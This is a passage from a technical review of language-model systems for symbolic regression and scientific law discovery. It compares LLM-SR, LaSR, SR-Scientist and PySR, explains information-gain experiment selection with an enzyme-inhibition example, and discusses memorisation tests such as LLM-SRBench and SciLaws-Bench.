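When Xia and colleagues stopped carrying equations from one round to the next, the share of problems solved to within 1% fell from 49% to 36% with Qwen3-Coder-480B, from 48% to 37% with GLM-4.5-Air and from 64% to 57% with GPT-OSS-120B. The models still received feedback within each round, so these drops measure only the value of keeping results between rounds. The two-term argument predicts such drops if the search often finds a law piece by piece.

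The models used the tools differently. Qwen and GLM used about 80% of their calls to test equations and 20% for analysis, mostly summary statistics. The two GPT-OSS models tended to write their own code to examine residuals, and the larger one sometimes worked out constants directly from the data.

### Feedback that changes the model's weights

In all these systems the language model itself stays the same, and results affect it only while they are in the prompt. Training can make the effect permanent. Xia and colleagues trained one of their five models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 1,024 invented equation-discovery problems, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as *SymbolicLM*. The reward depends on s, the mean percentage error of the best equation in an attempt:

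reward = (log 100 − log s) / (log 100 − log 0.1), limited to between 0 and 1

The logarithms are to base 10, so an error of 100% earns no reward, 10% earns a third of the full reward, 1% earns two thirds and 0.1% earns all of it. Partial rewards matter here for the same reason as partial success in the two-term argument. If only a perfect equation earned a reward, most attempts at a hard problem would earn nothing, and the model would have little to learn from.

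Training raised the share of benchmark problems that the model solved to within 1%, from 32% to 41%. Two of the researchers checked that no equation skeleton appeared in both the training problems and the benchmark, but both sets came from the same scientific settings, so the gain may be smaller in a field that the training did not cover.

*DIGEST* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the weights during the search for a single law. It takes one of the 24 layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and replaces the model's vocabulary of words with variables and mathematical operators, so the resulting model can write formulas but can't read a problem description. Each operator starts from the original model's representation of the matching word, such as "multiply".

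In each cycle of DIGEST, the layer generates 500 formulas, and a genetic algorithm evolves them for 25 generations. The best formula joins a list of the ten best found so far if it ranks among them. DIGEST picks one formula φ from that list at random and takes one training step to reduce −log π(φ), which makes φ and formulas with similar structure more probable. A second part of the training objective rewards variety to keep the layer from simply repeating φ. The updated layer then generates the next 500 formulas.

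Jin and colleagues tested this on 34 short formulas from the Nguyen and Livermore benchmarks, with 25 runs per formula. They counted a run as successful if its NMSE was below 10⁻¹².

| Starting formulas for the genetic algorithm | Nguyen | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.0% | 66.9% |
| Language-model layer, weights fixed | 90.7% | 72.9% |
| Language-model layer, weights updated | 93.3% | 74.0% |

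The genetic algorithm accounts for most of the successes. Updating the weights added 8 successes in 300 runs on Nguyen and 6 in 550 on Livermore, too few to be sure of a benefit. There is stronger evidence of a benefit in a version that uses all 24 layers. On Livermore, it succeeded in 73.1% of runs when training changed only the symbol vocabulary and 79.3% when training also adjusted the layers. However, the search took about ten times as long as with a single layer.

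### Comparisons with PySR

PySR uses no language model and no description of the problem, so it is the natural baseline for testing whether a closed-loop system is worth the resources it uses. But a system that beats PySR has the advantages of both the model's knowledge, which an open-loop system also has, and a different search method, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

The first results favoured the language model. In 2024, Shojaee and colleagues gave LLM-SR about 2,500 iterations and PySR more than two million. On the bacterial growth problem, PySR's out-of-domain normalised mean squared error (NMSE) was 1.01, slightly worse than predicting the mean, against 0.026 for LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 and 0.004 with Mixtral. On the second of two oscillator problems, however, the ranking depended on which language model LLM-SR used. PySR's out-of-domain NMSE was 0.0098, worse than LLM-SR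 with GPT-3.5 (0.00004) but better than LLM-SR with Mixtral (0.029).

LaSR also beat PySR in its designers' tests. PySR found 59 of 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, and LaSR found 67 with the settings that used the least compute. LaSR's headline figure of 72 is the total from four successive configurations, each tried only on the equations that the earlier ones had missed. Repeated runs of the same kind didn't raise PySR's total. Language models have probably memorised many of these equations, so Grayeli and colleagues also invented 41 that don't resemble known physics. On these, LaSR's R² (1 minus the NMSE) was 0.91 and PySR's was 0.07. However, the researchers designed this set to be hard for PySR. R² also has no lower limit, so if these figures are averages, a few very inaccurate predictions could explain much of the gap.

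Xia and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025, on the 129 synthetic problems of LLM-SRBench. An equation counted as accurate if it came within 1% of the true value at every test point, leaving out the worst 5% of points. PySR managed this on 29.5% of the problems. The looped systems, with five different models, scored as follows:

| Model | LaSR | LLM-SR | SR-Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 11.9% | 41.1% | 49.1% |
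| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.2% | 35.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 28.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.7% | 33.3% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 12.7% | 24.6% | 32.3% |

SR-Scientist beat PySR with all five models, LLM-SR beat it with three, and LaSR beat it with none. LaSR's result is surprising because it is built on PySR, but the difference in budgets explains at least part of it. PySR could test 100,000 candidates per problem, while the language-model systems had 1,000 model calls and at most 1,000 candidates. That limit suits a system in which the language model writes every equation, but it is too low for LaSR, which relies on random mutation for 99% of its steps.

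The design of the loop mattered as much as the model. GPT-OSS-120B was the second-worst of the five models in LLM-SR and by far the best in SR-Scientist, where it could examine the data. However, most of the accurate equations were close approximations of the true ones. SR-Scientist recovered the exact form in 7–8% of the problems and PySR in just under 5%, a difference of three or four problems out of 129.

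With no scientific context and a small budget, the language-model systems did much worse than PySR. In Jin and colleagues' tests, PySR succeeded in 74% of runs on Nguyen and 46% on Livermore, compared with 30% and 19% for LaSR, 14% and 17% for in-context symbolic regression, and 3% and 1% for LLM-SR. The test was harsh, because the language-model systems ran on 8-billion-parameter models and LLM-SR could write only 100 programs. How well a system appears to do also depends heavily on the measure. Merler and colleagues had reported an average R² of 0.996 for in-context symbolic regression on their own Nguyen tests, with more rounds of revision, but a formula can easily reach that R² without being the right one.

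In the same tests, other search methods that use no language model did better than PySR. iMCTS, which explores formulas as branches of a tree, succeeded in 93% of runs on Nguyen and 71% on Livermore, close to DIGEST's 93% and 74%. The genetic algorithm with random starting formulas also did much better than PySR. A looped system that beats PySR may therefore still do worse than a stronger conventional program.

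Xie and colleagues compared ways of dividing the work between PySR and a language model, on 74 textbook physics equations and seven harder ones. On the textbook equations, two arrangements clearly beat PySR alone. In both, the model read earlier results and chose the variables, operators and size limits, and PySR wrote the formulas. The arrangement that used fixed numerical rules to decide which formulas to keep did slightly better, and varied less between runs, than the one that left this decision to the model.

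Methods in which the model wrote the equations itself, including LLM-SR, did worse overall. On the harder problems, they were almost perfect when the equations had familiar forms but failed badly on bacterial growth and the stretching of aluminium, where Xie and colleagues think the model forced the data into familiar templates. On the textbook equations, steering PySR used about 4% as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as LLM-SR did.

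## The case for letting the system choose its experiments

Refinement can only use the measurements a system already has. If two laws fit those measurements equally well, as the power law and the true drag law nearly did, the feedback gives no reason to prefer the right one. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this an identifiability gap. More calls to the language model can't close it, so the system needs a measurement for which the two laws predict different results. The argument for an experiment loop is that a system should use its current hypotheses to choose what to measure next.

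### Two laws that agree until the substrate rises

Yuh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drug that slows down an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. The molecule that the enzyme acts on is its substrate. The drug may compete with the substrate for the same place on the enzyme, or it may attach somewhere else. The textbook rate laws for the two cases are:

competing drug: rate = V·S / (Kₘ(1 + I/K) + S)

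drug attached elsewhere: rate = V·S / ((Kₘ + S)(1 + I/K))

S and I are the amounts of substrate and drug, and V is the maximum rate. Kₘ is the amount of substrate that gives half the maximum rate without the drug. A smaller K means a stronger drug.

Without the drug, the two laws are the same equation, so no number of measurements made without it can show where the drug attaches. With the drug but little substrate, both denominators are close to Kₘ(1 + I/K), and the laws still nearly agree. They differ clearly when S is large, because the substrate then outcompetes a drug that binds at the same site and the rate returns to V, whereas a drug attached elsewhere still divides the rate by 1 + I/K.

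Abhyankar and colleagues found signs of the same problem in differential equations. These equations give the rate at which each quantity changes, so they can generate a trajectory from any starting point. The team used Operon, a conventional symbolic-regression program, to fit 63 simulated systems. Its median NMSE was 0.00008 on trajectories from the starting point in the training data, but 0.26 on trajectories from a new starting point.

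### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment that should reduce uncertainty the most. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 2 bits for four. The expected information gain of an experiment is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result is known.

The same quantity can be calculated from the results that each candidate predicts. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, writes the information about an equation's form as:

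information about form = H(Σ p(m)Pₘ) − Σ p(m)H(Pₘ)

Here p(m) is the current probability of form m, and Pₘ is the spread of results that m predicts, averaged over the plausible values of its constants. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the form were known.

An experiment can also narrow down the constants. Yuh and colleagues therefore add the two kinds of information:

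I(Y; M, Θ) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; Θ | M)

Y is the result, M is the form, and Θ represents the constants. The left side is the joint information gain, and the terms on the right are the information about the form and the information about the constants given the form.

Suppose that V = 100, Kₘ = 10 and I = 2, and that K is either 1 or 2. With two possible forms, that makes four equally likely candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Two experiments are available, one with little substrate and one with a lot. The candidates predict these rates:

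| Candidate | S = 1 | S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing, K = 1 | 3.2 | 97 |
| Competing, K = 2 | 4.8 | 98 |
| Elsewhere, K = 1 | 3.0 | 33 |
| Elsewhere, K = 2 | 4.5 | 50 |

Assume for simplicity that the instrument can't separate rates within 10% of each other but always separates rates that are further apart.

At S = 1, the reading is about 3 or about 4.6 with equal probability, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the form would not reduce this uncertainty, because each form predicts both readings equally often. The reading therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the form and 1 bit about K.

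At S = 1,000, the reading is about 97 with probability ½, and 33 or 50 with probability ¼ each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the drug competes, the reading is about 97 whatever K is, which leaves no uncertainty about the reading. If the drug attaches elsewhere, the reading could be 33 or 50, which leaves 1 bit. The average over the two cases is 0.5 bits, so the experiment yields 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit about the form and another 0.5 bits about K.

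A rule that counts only information about constants would select S = 1, which reveals nothing about where the drug attaches. The joint rule selects S = 1,000, which gives 1.5 bits of information, compared with 1 bit at S = 1. If the reading is 97, K is still unknown, and the best next experiment is the one at S = 1, which determines K.

### Bayesian Model Discovery, step by step

Yuh and colleagues built this calculation into a system called Bayesian Model Discovery, published in October 2026. A run starts with two to four measurements, which Claude Opus 5.5 uses to propose 12 possible forms of the law. On three of the four benchmarks, the prompt labels the inputs X₁, X₂ and so on without describing the problem, which makes it harder for the model to recognize the subject and recall the law.

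Software then fits the constants of each form by sequential Monte Carlo. It draws two sets of 500 possible values from a prior, which for a positive constant usually puts most of the probability between about 0.1 and 7. It then increases the data's influence gradually, weighting each value by its likelihood raised to a power β that rises from 0 to 1, because nearly all the values would fit too badly to be useful if the data counted fully from the start. At each stage it drops values that fit badly, copies those that fit well, and shifts the copies slightly to try nearby values.

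The final values show how uncertain the constants are. Multiplying the average weights from all the stages gives an estimate of the form's evidence, or marginal likelihood, which sets the form's probability as in Domke's method.

After every new measurement, the software refits the candidate forms and sends them to the model with the data, their evidence and their residuals. The model then proposes three more forms. The prompt calls for at least two with a different structure, which should limit anchoring on the current leading form. The software fits the new forms and keeps the 12 with the most evidence. Every fifth round, the model may also nominate up to two discarded forms for refitting on all the data.

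To estimate the joint information gain from a possible experiment, the software picks a form according to its probability, picks constants from that form's fitted values, and simulates a result. It divides the result's probability under that form and those constants by its average probability across the pool. The estimate is the mean logarithm of this ratio, typically over 128 simulated results. On most tasks, a numerical search from five starting points looks for the conditions with the highest estimated gain, and the system runs that experiment next.

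In one run, the true law, 1 − e^(−kX), did not enter the pool of candidate equations until there were nine measurements. It then ranked first, fell behind another candidate for a while, and returned to first as more data arrived. A system that kept only its best equation would have dropped the true one.

### The four-benchmark comparison

Yuh and colleagues tested the system on nine tasks about enzyme reactions, five from ecology and statistics, five about forces and motion, and nine from NewtonBench, a set of altered physical laws. Each task had three runs of 18 to 34 measurements. The comparison systems, which also used Claude Opus 5.5, included LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier experiment loop, and a language model that predicted results without writing an equation.

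Bayesian Model Discovery had the lowest final prediction error on all four benchmarks. It also recovered exact forms on all four, whereas LLM-AutoSciLab did so only on the enzyme tasks, where it recovered them less often and later than Bayesian Model Discovery.

Some of the conditions favoured the new system. LLM-AutoSciLab was tested without variable names, although its designers had deliberately kept names such as "substrate" and "inhibitor" in their own enzyme tests. It also produced usable predictions in only 8 of its 15 runs on the ecology and statistics tasks, so the error curves for those tasks cover different sets of runs. The test of exact forms left out 12 of the 84 runs because the permitted operators could not express the true law.

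The comparison also changes the proposals, the fitting and the choice of experiments at once. To isolate the effect of choosing experiments, Yuh and colleagues ran their own system with four selection rules: information about the form and constants together, information about the form only, information about the constants only, and random choice. The joint rule had the lowest final error on both benchmarks. On the enzyme tasks, it led for much of the later part of the run. On the force tasks, its error fell faster in the middle of the run, but the other rules had nearly caught up by the end.

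An earlier set of runs gives exact figures. The table shows the final error as a percentage of the error with random experiments.

| Rule | Enzymes | Ecology and statistics | Forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint information | 49% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Form only | 65% | 19% | 23% |
| Constants only | 55% | 29% | 10% |

The joint rule performed best on all three benchmarks, but its advantage varied widely. On the force tasks, its final error was about 400 times smaller than the error with random experiments in these runs, but the gap was small in the later runs. Each rule also started from its own set of proposals, so some of the differences could be due to luck in those proposals.

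A further set of development runs on the enzyme tasks showed a more modest benefit. Experiments the system chose led to a lower error than random ones in 19 of 27 paired runs. With chosen experiments, the average error in predicting the underlying rate law was 57% of the error with random experiments, but 94% when one of the nine tasks was left out.

In these runs, the right form for one reaction with two substrates first entered the pool after 9, 7 and 18 chosen experiments, and after 9, 5 and 7 random ones. Three runs per rule is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that well-chosen data led the language model to propose the right form sooner. Choosing experiments may mostly help to distinguish and fit forms that are already in the pool.

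### Measuring where the hypotheses disagree

A simpler rule is to measure where the candidates' predictions differ most. Abhyankar and colleagues justify it with the triangle inequality. If two predictions differ by d, at least one must be wrong by d/2 or more, whatever the result. With predictions of 97 and 33, at least one must be wrong by 32 or more.

LLM-AutoSciLab (May 2026) applies this rule in four steps. A small language model first writes hypotheses in batches of five, stopping at 20 or when new batches no longer change the mix of structures much. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini in the main tests, reviews them and suggests regions to explore. Within those regions, software looks for experiments with a high disagreement score:

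Δ(x) = standard deviation of log₁₀ f₁(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x)

Each f is one candidate's prediction. For the two enzyme laws with K = 1, the score is 0.014 at S = 1 and 0.23 at S = 1,000, so this rule also selects the experiment with plenty of substrate. Finally, the system updates the equations using PySR and a direct fit of the proposed skeletons. It also refits on random resamples of the data, and once the predictions are stable enough, it switches to experiments that refine the constants.

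The same researchers built ActiveSciBench to test such systems on 57 simulated enzyme reactions and 45 simulated gene networks. In the enzyme tasks, a system sets seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and four concentrations, without knowing which conditions matter. In the gene tasks, it turns genes up or down and has to work out which genes activate or repress which others.

With 20 experiments per gene network, LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the whole network in 31% of tasks, compared with 7% for the best alternative. On the enzyme tasks, with 60 experiments, its symbolic accuracy was 35%. The closest competitor reached 32%. It chose experiments based on disagreement among a fixed library of known mechanisms, and used no language model to propose laws. PySR reached 8% with experiments chosen in advance.

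The two systems' enzyme percentages seem to come from different sets of tasks. The competitor's figures match 12 successes on a set of 38 tasks that includes 3 hard ones, while LLM-AutoSciLab's match 20 successes on a set of 57 that includes 21 hard ones. The competitor did better on the easy tasks (7 of 9 against 5 of 9), and the two were about equal on the medium ones. The claim that proposing new mechanisms helps therefore depends on the hard tasks, where LLM-AutoSciLab succeeded on 9 of 21 and the competitor on 0 of 3. A system with a true success rate of 43%, which is what LLM-AutoSciLab scored on the hard tasks, would fail all three about one time in five.

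LLM-AutoSciLab also reports that the strongest competing systems that chose their own experiments needed about 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match its results. But its appendix describes a possible leak. Scores that compare candidate laws with the true law can enter the system's memory during a run, and the system can keep a candidate as its final answer if that score is clearly better. A scientist investigating an unknown law would have no such score, so these results may overstate what the system can do.

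### LLM-ACES: choosing where to start a trajectory

LLM-ACES (June 2026) applies the disagreement rule to differential equations. In each of 10 rounds, the language model proposes up to three sets of operators, such as one with sines and another with exponentials. PySR, not the language model, then searches for equations within each set. The system simulates the resulting equations from several starting points and requests a real trajectory of 20 points from the starting point where the simulations diverge most. A full run uses at most 220 data points and 30 model calls.

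Abhyankar and colleagues tested it on 122 systems from two collections, with anonymous variable names. Symbolic accuracy here is the average share of each system's component equations that had the right form.

| Method | ODEBench (63 systems) | ODEBase (59 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| PySR, fixed data | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| PySR, choosing by disagreement | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| PySR, choosing by modelled error | 62.3% | 65.0% |
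| LLM-ACES with GPT-4o-mini | 70.8% | 66.1% |
| LLM-ACES with Qwen3-32B | 69.2% | 69.5% |

Most of the improvement over fixed data did not require a language model. The third method, which models how PySR's validation error varies with the starting point and uses this to choose the next trajectory, came within nine percentage points of LLM-ACES. The second method did much worse even though it measures where candidates disagree, so measuring disagreement does not guarantee success. LLM-ACES also had far lower median prediction errors, but the three best methods all had median errors below a millionth, far too small for most laboratory instruments to detect.

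The methods that choose their data also use more starting points than the fixed-data methods, and this variety alone could explain much of their advantage. An ablation on 30 systems supports this. LLM-ACES recovered 26 systems when it chose starting points by its usual rule and 23 when it chose them at random. It also recovered 23 when the language model was replaced with a program that chose operator sets by trial and error. With one run per system, a difference of three could be chance. However, the version with random starting points lost six systems after solving them, and three of these were still unsolved at the end, which suggests that its data were worse at ruling out rival hypotheses.

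### Murphy's Model Discovery Agent

Murphy's system, from August 2026, uses the language model even less. GPT-5.6-Luna proposes new forms only at the start and when the best current form fits badly. In the enzyme tests, the software weights each form by e^(−BIC/2), where:

BIC = N log(RSS/N) + C log N

N is the number of measurements, RSS the sum of squared residuals and C the number of constants. With 25 measurements, an extra constant raises a form's weight only if it cuts RSS by at least 12%.

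The next experiment is the one with the greatest weighted disagreement:

Σ p(m)(μₘ − μ̄)² / σ²

Here μₘ is the prediction of form m, μ̄ the weighted average prediction, and σ the measurement error. The weights give implausible candidates little influence, whereas LLM-ACES counts every candidate equally. The formula is faster to compute than information gain, but the two can rank experiments differently. Distinguishing two equally likely forms yields at most 1 bit of information, so an experiment that separates their predictions by 10 measurement errors is practically as informative as one that separates them by 100, even though the second experiment's disagreement score is 100 times higher.

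Murphy tested the agent in three settings with small budgets:

- On the 57 enzyme tasks, it started with three measurements and chose 22 more.
- For 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, it started with two six-hour records and chose four more from 48 schedules of meals and insulin. It then had to predict blood glucose under 12 new schedules.
- For six simulated neurons, it started with two recordings and chose eight more from 90 patterns of electrical pulses.

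In all three settings, Murphy's agent predicted new experiments better than a language model that made predictions directly from the data. On the enzyme tasks, it also reached a given accuracy with fewer measurements than LLM-AutoSciLab. That comparison covers only 115 of 171 attempted runs, because the others did not allow a comparison at every budget. The agent also started with nine textbook mechanisms in its pool, and the benchmark's designers built most of their tasks from nine textbook mechanisms, so it probably had many of the right parts from the start.

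Murphy scores predictions rather than recovered laws, because different mechanisms can predict the same results. If two mechanisms give the same answer to every question a scientist will ask, no experiment is needed to separate them. This suggests choosing measurements for their effect on the predictions that matter. Yuh and colleagues tried such a rule in their earlier runs. It beat random choice on the two benchmarks where they tested it, but the joint rule had lower error on both.

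### What simulators leave out

All of these tests used simulators, which answer every request immediately and at the same cost. Real experiments can fail, and the most informative one may be impractical, for instance because it calls for more substrate than will dissolve. The main LLM-AutoSciLab tests had no measurement noise. When its designers added some, the system recovered complete gene networks much less often, even at moderate noise levels. In Murphy, Yuh and colleagues' enzyme tests, repeating an experiment returns exactly the same reading, so a system can't learn to average out noise as a laboratory would.

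Estimates of information gain also depend on well-calibrated uncertainty about the constants. In an earlier check, Yuh and colleagues supplied the correct form of a difficult two-substrate reaction and fitted it to 63 measurements. One constant had a true value of 50, but its 90% interval missed that value in all 27 datasets. The prior may be partly responsible, since it makes values above 7 unlikely. If a system assigns too little uncertainty to a wrong value, it will underestimate the information gain from the experiment that would correct it.

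A more basic limit is that the scores cover only the forms in the pool. Suppose the reading at S = 1,000 is 70. Neither enzyme law predicts this, but a drug that attaches in both places with different strengths could produce it. The experiment would then show that the pool is missing a form, but the language model would still have to propose it.

Choosing experiments by disagreement or information gain may never expose some gaps in the candidate equations. If no candidate includes acidity, each one predicts a rate that doesn't change with acidity, so neither criterion gives a reason to vary it. LLM-AutoSciLab partly addresses this, because its language model can suggest a region to explore for reasons that aren't in the current equations.

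One of Murphy's examples shows the limit. The true rate was proportional to a power of the substrate concentration, a form not among the benchmark's nine textbook mechanisms. After 15 measurements, the agent's best law was a curve that levels off at high concentrations, and its error was more than twice the passing threshold. LLM-AutoSciLab, which could use PySR's wider search, had found a power law that passed.

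## How far recalled knowledge reaches without data

A language model that writes the correct law from a description alone may have worked the law out, or it may be repeating an equation from its training text. The difference hardly matters for a textbook law, but no training text contains an undiscovered law, so a model can correctly propose one without seeing data only if it can work the law out.

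LLM-SR's results on two sets of problems suggest that its language model repeats equations it has already seen. On the equations from Feynman's physics lectures, long the standard test of symbolic regression, LLM-SR reached a low error in fewer than 20 iterations, often with its first proposals. The error fell more gradually on the new problems that Shojaee and colleagues designed.

LLM-SR's prompts contain no measurements, so its first proposals are data-blind. One Feynman problem asks for the intensity of light where two beams interfere, given their intensities I₁ and I₂ and their phase difference δ. The textbook law is:

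I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) cos δ

The starting program in the prompt was a weighted sum of I₁, I₂ and δ. In a single pass, the model replaced it with:

a√(I₁I₂) cos δ + bI₁ + cI₂ + d

This is the textbook law with its constants left blank and a spare constant added.

Shojaee and colleagues also measured how predictable the equations were to Mixtral-8x7B. Their measure was perplexity, which for an equation of N tokens is:

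PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | description and earlier tokens))

A perplexity (PPL) of 1 means the model is certain of every token. The probability of writing a whole equation of N tokens is PPL⁻ᴺ, so small differences in perplexity compound. For an equation of 20 tokens, the probability is about 12% at a perplexity of 1.11 and about one in a million at a perplexity of 2. The Feynman equations had much lower perplexity than the new ones, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of memorisation.

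Low perplexity is consistent with a model remembering an equation, but the model could also have derived it. A physicist who had forgotten the interference formula could derive it by adding two waves, and would find each symbol just as predictable as someone who remembered it. The new problems also contain terms that nobody would expect, such as x·cos(x) in the force on an oscillator, so their perplexity would be high even for a model that reasoned well. A better test changes familiar equations so that a model can't solve them just by remembering the printed form.

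### Rearranged laws and partly invented ones

Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench for this purpose. Of its 239 problems, 111 are rearranged Feynman equations and 128 (129 in later papers) are partly invented.

One of the Feynman equations gives the energy of an oscillator:

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

To rearrange it, software picks one of the inputs, say ω, and solves for it. Multiplying by 4, dividing by mx², subtracting ω₀² and taking the square root gives:

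ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²)

The data stay the same, but E is now an input and ω is the target. GPT-4o then writes a new problem description. The 100 original equations yielded 471 candidates. The designers dropped 53 that the software could not solve and 307 that were too long compared with the originals, which left 111.

For the invented problems, GPT-4o listed familiar terms for a scientific setting and then made up plausible new ones. One of the resulting equations describes how the concentration A of a chemical changes over time:

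dA/dt = −kA² + qA²/(βA⁴ + 1)

The first term is the standard law for a reaction in which two molecules of A must meet, and the second is invented. With all three constants set to 1, the terms are −9 and +0.11 at A = 3, so the standard law alone is nearly right. At A = 0.1 they are −0.01 and +0.01, which almost cancel, so the standard law alone is badly wrong. GPT-4o also judged whether each equation was new, and two experts checked that each was plausible.

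The table gives the symbolic accuracy of several methods, in percent. Apart from PySR, all of them used GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Rearranged | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-blind | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| SGA | 9.9 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| LaSR | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 28.1 |
| LLM-SR | 31.5 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 9.9 | 20.2 |
| PySR | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

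Shojaee and colleagues conclude that a system must combine prior knowledge with data. LLM-SR's results support this. It used both and solved 35 of the 111 rearranged problems, compared with 8 using only prior knowledge and 9 using only data. But SGA and LaSR also used both and solved 11 and 7, so returning results to the model can't fully explain LLM-SR's lead.

### What the comparison leaves open

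The data-blind baseline used five proposals per problem. The looped systems had 1,000 model calls each, and LLM-SR generates four proposals per call. The BFGS optimiser fitted the constants for both the baseline and LLM-SR, so fitting does not explain the gap between them, but the number of proposals might.

The published score of 7.2% on the rearranged problems, with five proposals each, doesn't show how many the model would solve with more proposals. If every problem were equally hard, the score would imply a chance of about 1.5% per proposal, because 1 − (1 − 0.015)⁵ ≈ 0.072. At that rate, 25 independent proposals would solve about 31% of the problems, practically the same as LLM-SR. At the other extreme, if the model knows eight of the equations and has no chance on the rest, even thousands of proposals would solve only 7.2%.

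The designers also say they removed rearranged problems that Llama-3.1-8B could solve by direct sampling, without data. Such a filter lowers the data-blind score by removing problems that a model can solve without data. The size of the effect is unclear, because the published counts leave no problems for this filter to have removed (471 − 53 − 307 is already 111), and the same Llama model still solved 3.6% of the remaining problems data-blind.

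Shojaee and colleagues give another argument that language models rely on memory. Language-model systems did much worse on rearranged Feynman equations than on original ones of the same length, even when the formulas were short. But the rearranged equations also seem to be harder for PySR, a program with no memory of physics. It found 59 of the 100 original equations in Grayeli and colleagues' tests, but its symbolic accuracy on the rearranged equations was 8.1%. The two tests used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the formulas themselves, which often contain roots and quotients. PySR came within 10% of the true value at every test point on 57% of the rearranged problems, more than any other method, so it often found a close fit with the wrong form.

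The partly invented problems are better evidence, because no textbook contains the invented terms. Data-blind prompting found the right form only twice on these problems, both times in physics. Recalled knowledge can still supply part of such a law. The true equation in LLM-SR's bacterial growth problem multiplies an invented temperature factor by S/(K + S), a standard nutrient factor from 1949. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the scientific description from LLM-SR's prompts on one of the oscillator problems, the normalised mean squared error rose from 0.0000002 to 0.00005 in-domain and from 0.00004 to 0.007 out-of-domain. The description therefore helped even though the model could not have memorised the law.

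### Scores in 2026

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and scores on the partly invented problems have risen since. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (October 2026), Li, Hu and colleagues reported that their system, HarnessSR, came within 1% of the true values on 65.4% of these problems, by the same measure as Xia and colleagues. With the same small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, SR-Scientist reached 46.5% and LLM-SR reached 34.1%. PySR alone reached 32.8%. These figures measure numerical accuracy, so they can't be compared with the symbolic scores in the table. HarnessSR's 65.4% is only slightly higher than the 63.6% that SR-Scientist reached in 2025 with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

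HarnessSR tunes the instructions and the order of steps on training problems and leaves the language model unchanged. Before tuning, the system scored 5.4%, far below PySR alone. Since tuning did not change the model's knowledge, most of the improvement must come from how the system used that knowledge and the test results.

Exact recovery still seems rare. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) compared seven looped methods on these problems, giving each 300,000 tokens per run with GPT-4o-mini. It ranked the methods on every problem and averaged the ranks. For symbolic accuracy, all seven averages were between 1.16 and 1.35, so the methods must usually have tied for first place. Symbolic scores on this benchmark have been low, so most of these ties probably occurred because every method failed.

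The same researchers also tested one-shot proposals, made without feedback, on six biomedical datasets, this time with GPT-4o. The table shows the mean squared error on three of them. The simple loop returns results to the model, but only the full system, IGSR, scores each term separately.

| Dataset | One-shot, constants fitted | Simple loop | IGSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin clearance in patients | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
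| Pausing of an enzyme on DNA | 0.0130 | 0.0119 | 0.0111 |
| Simulated lung tumour with chemotherapy | 86 | 21 | 0.0013 |

On the first two datasets, which come from real measurements, a single proposal was nearly as good as the simple loop. On the simulated tumour, where an exact law exists, its error was more than 60,000 times that of IGSR. Fitting the constants was essential, because without it the one-shot error on warfarin was about 5,300. One-shot proposals with fitted constants also had a lower average error than LLM-SR on four of the six datasets, although LLM-SR might have done better if its designers had run it.

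### What current models can recall

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct data-blind test of current models in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench (September 2026), contains 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each with real data and at least one published formula.

The first test measures how many of the formulas a model already knows. In each of five attempts, the model sees every variable's name, symbol, unit, description and typical range, but no data, and writes the standard formula as a Python function. The formula counts as recalled if at least three of the five answers have the same structure as the best published formula. GPT-4.1 judges whether they match, and it agreed with a panel of experts on 89% of a sample.

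GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of the Feynman equations but only 33.9% of the research formulas. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most research formulas, 44.1%, and GPT-4o-mini the fewest, 15.3%. All fourteen models recalled the same 11 of the 118 research formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law for how much light a solution absorbs, and all fourteen failed to recall the same 46.

These figures show which formulas a model writes readily, but an open-loop search could find more. If a model writes the right formula with probability 0.2, it passes the three-in-five test only 6% of the time, yet a set of 20 proposals would include the formula 99% of the time. An evaluator with data could then pick it out. Generate-and-select might therefore still find some of the 46 formulas that no model recalled.

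### Real laws and parallel worlds

SciLaws-Bench uses each problem in two ways. In the real setting, a model gets the measurements and tries to predict held-out data better than the best published formula. In the parallel setting, the model starts with no data and chooses what to measure in a simulator whose hidden law is an altered version of a published one. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake gains a term for energy lost with distance. The model can run code for up to 30 turns in both settings, so both are closed-loop tests.

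The two settings are scored differently. In the real setting, a proposed formula is scored on its prediction error, and it beats the published formula if its error is at least 4% lower. In the parallel setting, it is scored on its structure, and it gets 0.5 for matching the published form, 0.75 for also including most of the added terms, and 1 for matching the full altered law. Scores therefore can't be compared across settings, but familiar laws can be compared with unfamiliar ones within each setting. The table gives averages over the fourteen models.

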